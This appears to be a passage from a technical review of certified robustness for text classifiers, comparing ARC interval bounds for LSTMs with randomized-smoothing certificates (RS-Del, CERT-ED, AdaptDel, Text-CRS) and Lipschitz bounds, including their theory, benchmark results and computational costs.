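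The number of joins is a plausible cause of ARC's loose bounds. When exactly three of the first 20 words are duplicated, ARC has joined the results of up to 1,140 placements. When a text has three stop words and exactly three are deleted, there is only one placement. Each duplication also adds a word to the input, which gives the errors in the products inside the LSTM one more step in which to grow.

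A simple test of these hypotheses would be to permit duplication only for the five stop words and repeat both sweeps. If duplication became as harmless as deletion, the cause would be the number and kind of words that can be duplicated. If certified accuracy still fell much faster than exhaustive accuracy, the extra steps would be the more likely cause. Neither paper includes this experiment.

### What theory says about intervals

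*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows that loose interval bounds are avoidable in principle. It proves that for every continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function as closely as desired and whose interval bounds are as close as desired to the function's true range. The paper gives an example of two small networks that compute the same function. On inputs between 0 and 1, the true outputs lie in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.5] for one network and [0, 1] for the other.

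Loose bounds therefore come from a network's weights rather than the function it computes. By this theorem, some other network could behave in almost the same way as the ASCC network, which was robust on most reviews but certified on none, and have tight bounds. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful. Their construction needs a fine grid over the whole input region, so it doesn't show how large a practical network would need to be.

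By contrast, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no single feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, can be certified by interval arithmetic around all three points of a small dataset for every radius below 1. The points lie on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. As the radius approaches 1, the regions around them come arbitrarily close to touching at −1 and 1.

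The network is continuous, and its output must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it is 0 at −1. For the same reason, it is 0 at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network gives the same output at two different inputs, the interval bound for some smaller interval strictly between them contains that output. So there is an interval inside (−1, 1) whose bound contains 0. The classifier is right everywhere on it, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this. A network with one hidden layer can classify all these regions correctly if no proof is required.

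The two theorems are compatible. The 2019 theorem implies that a certifiable network exists for any one radius below 1, such as 0.9, while the 2021 theorem rules out a single network that works for all such radii. Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer, and it applies even when the regions stay well apart. If points with alternating labels lie 2 apart and the radius is α, no such network can be certified on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them, which is nine or more points at a radius of 0.5.

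These results transfer to ARC only by analogy. Mirman and colleagues extend their results to other bounded, non-decreasing activation functions, which would include those inside an LSTM, but their networks never multiply two varying numbers, as LSTM gates do. A perturbation space is also a finite set of sentences, so it doesn't expand continuously until it touches its neighbour. If the boxes around positive and negative sentences stay well apart, the theorem about touching regions doesn't limit their certification. It does suggest that intervals should fail first on specifications that allow enough edits to bring reviews with opposite labels close together.

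### What theory says about the cost of exact answers

A certifiable network exists, but *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* gives a reason to doubt that it can be built efficiently, in general, from a network that is already robust. The paper studies the problem of estimating the smallest and largest outputs of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the permitted error is below 1/2, this is harder than the NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP. At 1/2 or more it is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both is always close enough. The result applies to any method of bounding, not only to intervals. It concerns the worst case over all networks without recurrence, so it doesn't imply that training on bounds must fail for a particular classifier.

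The closest hardness result for recurrent networks is in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) prove that, for a recurrent network that chooses actions, computing the exact share of possible internal states that lead to an undesired action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Certifying a text classifier is a different problem, because it only requires determining whether any sentence in a finite list of permitted sentences gets the wrong label.

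If the rules and budgets are fixed, the number of sentences the edits can produce grows only polynomially with the length of the text. Running the network on each one determines in polynomial time whether any of them changes the prediction, though the polynomial may be too large for this to be practical. Worst-case hardness can arise only when the budgets or the number of rules grow with the text.

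Exact certification is probably intractable when any number of words can be substituted. Suppose each word has one synonym, so that every position holds one of two values, and a recurrent network copies these values into a state large enough to hold them. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* describes how units with a step function can compute "not", "and" and "or". Further layers of such units could evaluate any logical formula on the stored values, with the classifier making an error on some variant exactly when the formula has a solution. An exact certifier would then have to recognise formulas without solutions, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. This argument is a sketch, not a published theorem about LSTMs, and trained classifiers need not resemble the networks in it. Interval methods avoid the difficulty by sometimes giving no answer.

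More precise methods for recurrent networks could narrow the gap but would need more computation. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for invariants, conditions on the state that hold at every step, which reduces the problem to verifying a network without recurrence. Marzari and Marchesini note that precise invariants are hard to find for non-linear networks and that the results are often conservative. They also warn that methods that enclose the reachable states accumulate errors over long sequences, as Jia and colleagues suspected of LSTMs. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replace intervals with polyhedra and use gradient descent to refine them for the property being verified. They verified networks for images, speech and motion-sensor data that earlier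 methods could not handle. To help with duplication, such a method would also have to join the states of histories with different lengths, and nobody appears to have tested how much precision the joins would lose.

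## Other certificates for insertions, deletions and reordering

ARC follows a network's computation step by step, so its rules must fit the network's design. Apart from a one-layer Transformer prototype, it covers only LSTMs and their close relatives. Later work on edits that change the length of a text has mostly used randomized smoothing, which needs no access to the network's weights. Smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs a classifier on each and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate applies to this vote. Its proof uses only each label's share of the votes and the rule for making the copies, so the classifier can be of any kind, including a large pre-trained Transformer.

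The first smoothing methods for text handled only substitutions. SAFER (2020) replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words behind a mask symbol. Their certificates cover only texts of the original length, so a text with even one inserted word falls outside the certified set.

### Voting on shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to edits that change a text's length. It deletes each word independently with a fixed probability p, often 90% or more, and takes a vote over the predictions of a classifier trained on such shortened texts. The certificate gives an edit distance r within which the answer stays the same, so no combination of r or fewer insertions, deletions and substitutions can change it, whatever words they use.

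Random deletion alone protects against insertions and substitutions. Suppose an attacker replaces r words of a text x to get z. A copy of z loses all r new words with probability pʳ, and a copy of x loses the r original words with the same probability. Once those words are gone, both texts have the same words left, so the classifier treats their copies identically. The votes can differ only on the other copies, so the correct label's share of the vote falls by at most 1 − pʳ.

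With a deletion rate of 0.9, two labels and a 75% vote for the correct one, the numbers are as follows.

| Edits | Largest possible fall (points) | Vote that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 47.9 |

The certificate covers two edits but not three, because after three the correct label could lose its majority.

Substitutions are the worst case. If the attacker only inserts words, a copy loses all r of them with probability pʳ and is then an ordinary copy of the original text x. At least 0.75 × pʳ of the votes therefore stay correct, which is 54.7% after three insertions and 49.2% after four. If the attacker only deletes words, a copy of x loses those same r words with probability pʳ and is then an ordinary copy of the shortened text. At most 25% of the copies of x are misclassified, so at most 0.25/pʳ of the copies of the shortened text are, and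 at least 53.0% of the votes stay correct after six deletions. The same 75% vote certifies two edits of any kind, three insertions or six deletions.

Huang and colleagues prove the general bound by comparing two texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. They could not use the standard proof technique for smoothing, which finds the exact worst-case classifier, because the set of texts within a given edit distance is too irregular. Their bound is sound but may be loose.

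The exact vote is unknown in practice, because a 20-word sentence has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible selections of surviving words, and a long review has far too many to try. The method therefore draws a sample of copies and computes a lower confidence limit for the share of correct votes. If 3,000 of 4,000 copies vote correctly, the 95% limit is about 73.9%, and the certificate still covers two edits. If 75 of 100 do, the limit is about 67%, and the certificate covers only one edit.

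*RS-Del* gives the certificate for two labels. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any number of labels and applied it to natural language. Each edit can move votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so r edits can close a gap of up to 2(1 − pʳ) between them. A text with 60% of votes for "sport" and 25% for "business" has a gap of 35 points. At p = 0.9, one edit can close 20 points and two can close 38, so the certificate covers one edit.

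### How many edits a vote can absorb

If p is the deletion rate, r edits can reduce even a unanimous vote to 50% once pʳ falls to one half, so the radius cannot exceed log(0.5)/log(p). This limit is 6 edits for a deletion rate of 90% and 68 for 99%. A higher rate raises the limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to use.

Trading accuracy for a larger radius works best on very long inputs. Huang and colleagues first tested the method on malware detection, where the units are the bytes of a program file. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum of 138, while the detector's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. At that rate, a file of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left.

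Texts are much shorter. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained Transformer, on shortened texts from five datasets. The tasks were classifying news by topic (AG News), classifying film reviews (IMDB), and detecting spam (SpamAssassin), unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then the median radius in words.

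| Deletion rate | Ceiling | AG News (38 words) | IMDB (231) | SpamAssassin (228) | LUN (270) | SatNews (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 94.8 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 94.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 94.8 / 0 | 94.3 / 0 | 98.2 / 0 | 99.3 / 0 | 95.0 / 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3 / 2 | 89.6 / 1 | 97.8 / 3 | 98.9 / 3 | 95.6 / 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7 / 3 | 88.3 / 2 | 97.8 / 6 | 98.3 / 6 | 93.2 / 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8 / 3 | 85.6 / 3 | 97.8 / 10 | 96.1 / 10 | 92.1 / 8 |
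| 99% | 68 | 25.1 / 0 | 68.0 / 6 | 84.2 / 25 | 86.9 / 19 | 85.8 / 16 |

At a 50% deletion rate, the radius is 0 everywhere because certifying even one edit would require a unanimous vote, and a confidence limit is always slightly below 100%. At 99%, the AG News classifier is guessing among four topics because most copies of a 38-word story contain no words.

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails have almost the same average length, but at a 90% deletion rate the median radius is 2 for the reviews and 6 for the emails, so length is not the only factor. A few words can decide a review's sentiment, and most copies lose those words, while the signs of spam are probably spread through the whole message. Huang and colleagues similarly note that sentiment can depend on one adjective, while fake news usually shows in more global features.

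A single deletion rate also works poorly for some text lengths. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that long texts keep about the same number of words. If the base rate is 90% and the average text has 230 words, an average text keeps 23. A 460-word text then gets a rate of 95%, which also leaves 23 words but raises the maximum number of edits that can be certified from 6 to roughly 13. Texts shorter than average stay at 90%, because a lower rate could reduce their certified radius to 0. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group.

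The proof is then harder, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate of the altered text. This makes a given shortened copy slightly more or less likely, by a factor that depends on how many words it keeps. Huang and colleagues bound the effect by assuming that the correct votes fall on the copies that lose the most probability, which makes the calculation a knapsack problem that a greedy rule solves. They then check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to the radius. The bound depends only on the lengths of the texts and the number of words they share, so a radius of four edits requires checking only 15 combinations.

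On Yelp reviews, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN, the adaptive methods raised the mean radius by more than 50% on average, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points. The paper also reports that the median number of certified texts grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only four or five more edits. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words and a few hundred positions, each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million.

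### Edit distance and lists of rules

Deletion smoothing certifies every text within a given edit distance of the input, while ARC certifies the sentences that a user's rules can produce. Those sentences often all lie within the distance that deletion smoothing certifies. A duplication is one insertion and a synonym swap is one substitution, so two duplications and two swaps stay within edit distance 4. For the 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word, a radius of 4 covers all 836,311 ways of making these edits, along with more than 3 × 10²² other texts.

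Restricting the set of permitted words does not improve the smoothing certificate, because its bound depends only on the words the two texts share. Replacing "film" with "movie" therefore lowers the guaranteed vote as much as replacing it with "carburettor". With a deletion rate of 90%, a radius of 4 requires a vote of at least 84.4% for the correct label. Counting each kind of edit separately lowers this requirement slightly. For two substitutions and two insertions, the vote v must exceed 80.7%, because the substitutions lower it by at most 19 percentage points, the insertions leave at least 81% of the remainder, and (v − 0.19) × 0.81 must exceed one half.

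Such a vote is hard to get from a short sentence. At a deletion rate of 90%, a copy of a 20-word sentence keeps two words on average, and 12% of the copies keep none. These empty copies all get the same label, so the other label can never get more than 88% of the vote. The film-review specification Sreview is harder still. It allows six substitutions through its two phrase rules and two synonym swaps, two deletions through removing "one of", and one insertion through doubling a punctuation mark. These nine edits need a radius of 9, which requires a deletion rate above 92.6% and leaves fewer than two words of a 20-word sentence on average. ARC certified 74.2% of the SST2 test sentences against Sreview.

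Deletion smoothing cannot give a useful certificate against unlimited synonym substitution. If all n words may change, the radius must be n, which requires the probability of deleting every word, pⁿ, to be at least one half. At least half of the copies are then empty, so the vote has the same winner for every text of that length. Interval bounds cover this case in one step per word.

Deletion smoothing does better on reordering than its radius suggests. Swapping two adjacent words takes two edits, so a radius of 2 covers one swap. But the original and reordered texts give the same copies once the moved word is deleted, so by the general bound in *RS-Del*, one move lowers the vote by at most 1 − p, the same as a single substitution, however far the word moves. The prediction with a 75% vote in the earlier example is therefore certified against any two moves, whereas the rule language needs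 19 rules to move one word anywhere in a 20-word sentence. Deletion smoothing still cannot certify large rearrangements, such as reversing a sentence of 20 different words, which takes 19 moves.

Edit distance also allows edits that change a text's meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which are one substitution apart. A classifier with a certificate of radius 1 on the first must give the second the same label, so one of the two answers is wrong if the task is to tell liking from hating. In sentiment analysis, a correct classifier should change its answer on many neighbours of a short review, so a large radius would be a defect. A specification can largely avoid this problem because the user chooses the permitted words.

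### Smoothing word order and word vectors separately

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) smooths the network's numerical input. It pads every text to a fixed length n and represents it as a list of word vectors and a permutation that gives their order. Each word-level operation changes the vectors, the permutation or both, and has its own random noise.

| Operation | Noise used for the vote | Measure of the change |
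|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | random synonyms, with close ones more likely | the ranks of the chosen synonyms, added up |
| Reordering | random shuffling within groups of λ words | the number of places each word moves, added up |
| Insertion | shuffling of the whole text and Gaussian noise on the vectors | places moved, and the length of the change in the vectors |
| Deletion | shuffling of the whole text and random blanking of words | places moved, and the number of words deleted |

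The substitution noise in Text-CRS is meant to improve on SAFER, which picks every listed synonym with the same probability. Text-CRS picks closer synonyms more often, so if "excellent" is closer to "good" than "admirable" is, it replaces "good" with "excellent" more often. Replacing every word of a 50-word text with its fourth-closest synonym has size 50 × 4 = 200, so a radius of 200 covers that change.

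For reordering, the radius is the group size λ times the gap between the two largest vote shares. With groups of 40 words and vote shares of 90% and 5%, the radius is 40 × 0.85 = 34 places, summed over all words. Exchanging two neighbours moves each by one place, so the certificate covers 17 separate exchanges. It also covers moving one word by 17 places, which shifts each of the 17 words it passes by one place.

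Text-CRS represents a text as a fixed number of word vectors, so to insert a word it drops the last vector, puts the new word's vector in that slot and then moves it to the right place. The measured change is therefore the distance between the new word's vector and the dropped one, which often represents a blank. To delete a word, it replaces the word with a blank and moves the blank to the end. Both operations need a certificate that covers reordering and changes to the vectors together, and Zhang and colleagues prove one for the case where the noise shuffles the whole text.

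The table gives certified accuracy at the lowest noise level for an LSTM and BERT, a pre-trained Transformer. The top row gives the uncertified accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| | AG News, LSTM | AG News, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 91.8 | 93.7 | 86.2 | 91.5 |
| SAFER, substitution | 86.4 | 92.0 | 77.8 | 86.4 |
| Text-CRS, substitution | 88.8 | 92.8 | 84.0 | 89.6 |
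| Text-CRS, reordering | 92.4 | 95.6 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| Text-CRS, insertion | 88.6 | 93.6 | 82.2 | 90.8 |
| Text-CRS, deletion | 91.2 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 |

These figures look far better than ARC's, but they measure something weaker. The paper's definition of certified accuracy sets no minimum radius, so a text counts even if its certificate covers very little. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, and eventually drops abruptly to zero. Each figure also comes from only 500 test texts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

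The radius for deletions can be small. For a near-unanimous vote, it is roughly the largest δ for which C(n, δ), the number of ways to choose δ of the text's n words, is below the ratio of the two largest vote shares. Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, which limits that ratio to about 14,500 even if every copy votes alike. The radius is then at most three deletions for a 43-word text, since C(43, 3) is 12,341, and at most one for a 215-word text.

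The Text-CRS paper's introduction claims a 64% improvement over the best earlier methods. This is the gap between the five-attack averages of Text-CRS (81.7%) and SAFER (17.3%), with SAFER scored as zero on the four attacks it does not cover. On the fifth, the synonym-substitution attack TextFooler, Text-CRS has 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%. The paper also states that Text-CRS beats SAFER and CISS, another smoothing method for substitutions, in every setting, but its results contain two exceptions. In one of them, BERT on IMDB with high noise, CISS leads by 84.0 to 78.8. ARC certified deletions two years before Text-CRS, which the paper claims was the first method to do so.

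In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the reordering certificate cannot cover arbitrary deletions or insertions. Deleting the first word of a text that fills all n places moves a blank by n − 1 places and each of the n − 1 remaining words by one place, a total of 2(n − 1). For a text of more than two words, this exceeds the largest possible reordering radius, n, and the same count applies to insertions. This is the worst case, however. In a text that fills less than half of the padded length, the blank only has to move past the remaining words, and a confident vote can still cover the deletion.

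For insertions and deletions, Text-CRS shuffles the whole text before every vote. If that shuffle makes all orders equally likely, the vote cannot depend on the original order, so every reordering is safe without any radius. The published formula is then stricter than necessary, and only the change in the vectors should limit the certificate. Such a classifier ignores word order entirely and gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label, but this seems to reduce accuracy little on these datasets. With the strongest shuffling, BERT's certified accuracy for reordering on IMDB was 91.8%, about the same as its ordinary accuracy.

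Text-CRS can certify combinations of edits, but only through its insertion certificate. Zhang and colleagues point out that this certificate also applies to the other three operations, since it limits how far words move in total and how much their vectors change in total, whichever edits cause this. A synonym substitution, a swap of two neighbouring words and an inserted word are safe together if their combined movement and combined vector change are both within the limits. The other three certificates cover one operation each, and each belongs to a classifier trained with its own noise. The insertion classifier has the noisiest vectors, and it had the lowest certified accuracy of the four for the LSTMs at medium and high noise. The experiments test one kind of attack at a time, so they don't show how large a combination the certificate can cover.

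A user also can't tell from the insertion radius which words an attacker may insert, because the radius limits the Euclidean length of the change in the vectors. Huang and colleagues found that the radii reported for Text-CRS are smaller than the greatest distance between two word vectors, so for some words even one insertion falls outside the radius.

### Bounding the change per edit

A classifier can also be certified against edit distance without a vote. Suppose a network's score for the correct label exceeds the runner-up's by 2.4, and a single edit to any text can change this gap by at most 1. After two edits the gap is still at least 0.4, so the label stays the same. The greatest change per edit is called a Lipschitz constant. If it is known in advance, one ordinary run of the network gives both the answer and a certificate that holds with certainty.

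Rocamora and colleagues (2025) built such a certificate for convolutional networks and character edits. These networks suit the idea because they work on short windows of neighbouring symbols. If the network sums the results over all windows, an insertion replaces the few windows that span the insertion point and shifts the rest. With windows of three symbols, it removes two terms from the sum and adds three. In an LSTM, by contrast, an inserted symbol can alter every later state.

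It is hard to keep the change per edit small without making the network too weak to classify well. Huang and colleagues write in *AdaptDel* that this certificate yields much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than smoothing. They are judging a competitor to their own method, but the result is plausible. A limit on the change per edit must hold for every possible text, so it restricts the network even on texts that nobody will ever submit.

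### Strength of the guarantee, models and cost

The four approaches differ in what a user gets and has to pay for.

| | Certified set | Guarantee | Models | Work per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | sentences that the user's rules and budgets allow | certain | LSTMs and relatives | interval steps, linear in length and exponential in the number of rules |
| Deletion smoothing | all texts within r edits | 95% confidence in *CERT-ED* | any | 5,000 runs on short copies in *CERT-ED* |
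| Text-CRS | limited movement and change in the vectors | 99.9% confidence | any | about 100,000 runs |
| Lipschitz bound | all texts within r character edits | certain | convolutional | one run |

A certificate with 95% confidence may be wrong because the sample of copies was unusually favourable. Over the 7,600 test stories of AG News, this confidence level allows up to 380 such errors on average, though the true number is probably far lower. Sampling more copies makes a stricter level practical. Huang and colleagues allow the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, unlimited computation and even access to the source of randomness, but the certificate covers only the true vote, and a prediction from a small sample can differ from that vote when the margin is narrow.

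Where both approaches apply, the statistical one can certify more. In the ARC paper's comparison on two synonym substitutions, SAFER has a certified accuracy of 86.7% and ARC 79.6%, though SAFER's guarantee holds with high probability and ARC's with certainty. Deletion smoothing is harder to compare with ARC because ARC was tested with a much smaller network and certifies against a far smaller set of altered texts. On IMDB, deletion smoothing had a median radius of 2 at a deletion rate of 90%, so at least half of the reviews were certified against any two edits. ARC certified 71.0% of IMDB reviews against two synonym swaps.

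*RS-Del* describes ARC as feasible only for small rule sets and limited to LSTMs. The first point is fair for the number of rules but not for the number of replacements. A single ARC rule could replace a word with any of 50,000 others with almost no extra computation, but the box around all their vectors would be so wide that the proof would probably fail. With smoothing, by contrast, vocabulary size doesn't affect the bound, but each additional edit reduces the vote margin.

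Smoothing often protects a classifier well beyond the certified radius. Huang and colleagues attacked the IMDB classifiers with TextFooler, which can replace any number of words. Accuracy under attack was 8.0% for the ordinary RoBERTa and 54.0% for the smoothed one, though the median certificate at that deletion rate covers two edits. Part of the gain may come from the test conditions, because each attack was limited to ten minutes, a timeout counted as a success for the defence, and smoothed classifiers are slow to run. Against Clare, an attack that can also insert words, every attempt on the smoothed SatNews classifiers ran out of time, so their accuracy under attack equals their accuracy without an attack.

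The time limit also distorts the comparison between defences. RanMASK has no guarantee against insertions, yet on IMDB it kept 81.9% accuracy against the word-insertion attack BAE-I, while CERT-ED kept 71.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to CERT-ED's faster responses, which give an attacker more attempts in the same time. On AG News, the Clare attack made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK.

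Deletion makes smoothing faster because the classifier reads only what is left of each copy. At a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED took 2.4 seconds to certify an average AG News story and 3.3 seconds for an IMDB review. RanMASK, whose copies keep their full length, took 4.0 and 13.3 seconds. ARC took 0.17 seconds to certify an SST2 sentence against three synonym swaps, but the texts were much shorter and the network much smaller.

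The methods differ more in daily use. A network trained with ARC needs one run per prediction, and its owner can compute certificates separately or skip them. A smoothed classifier predicts by a vote over sampled copies of the text, so it needs many runs even when nobody wants a certificate. CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies per prediction, so at a deletion rate of 90% the classifier processes about as many words as 100 complete texts contain.
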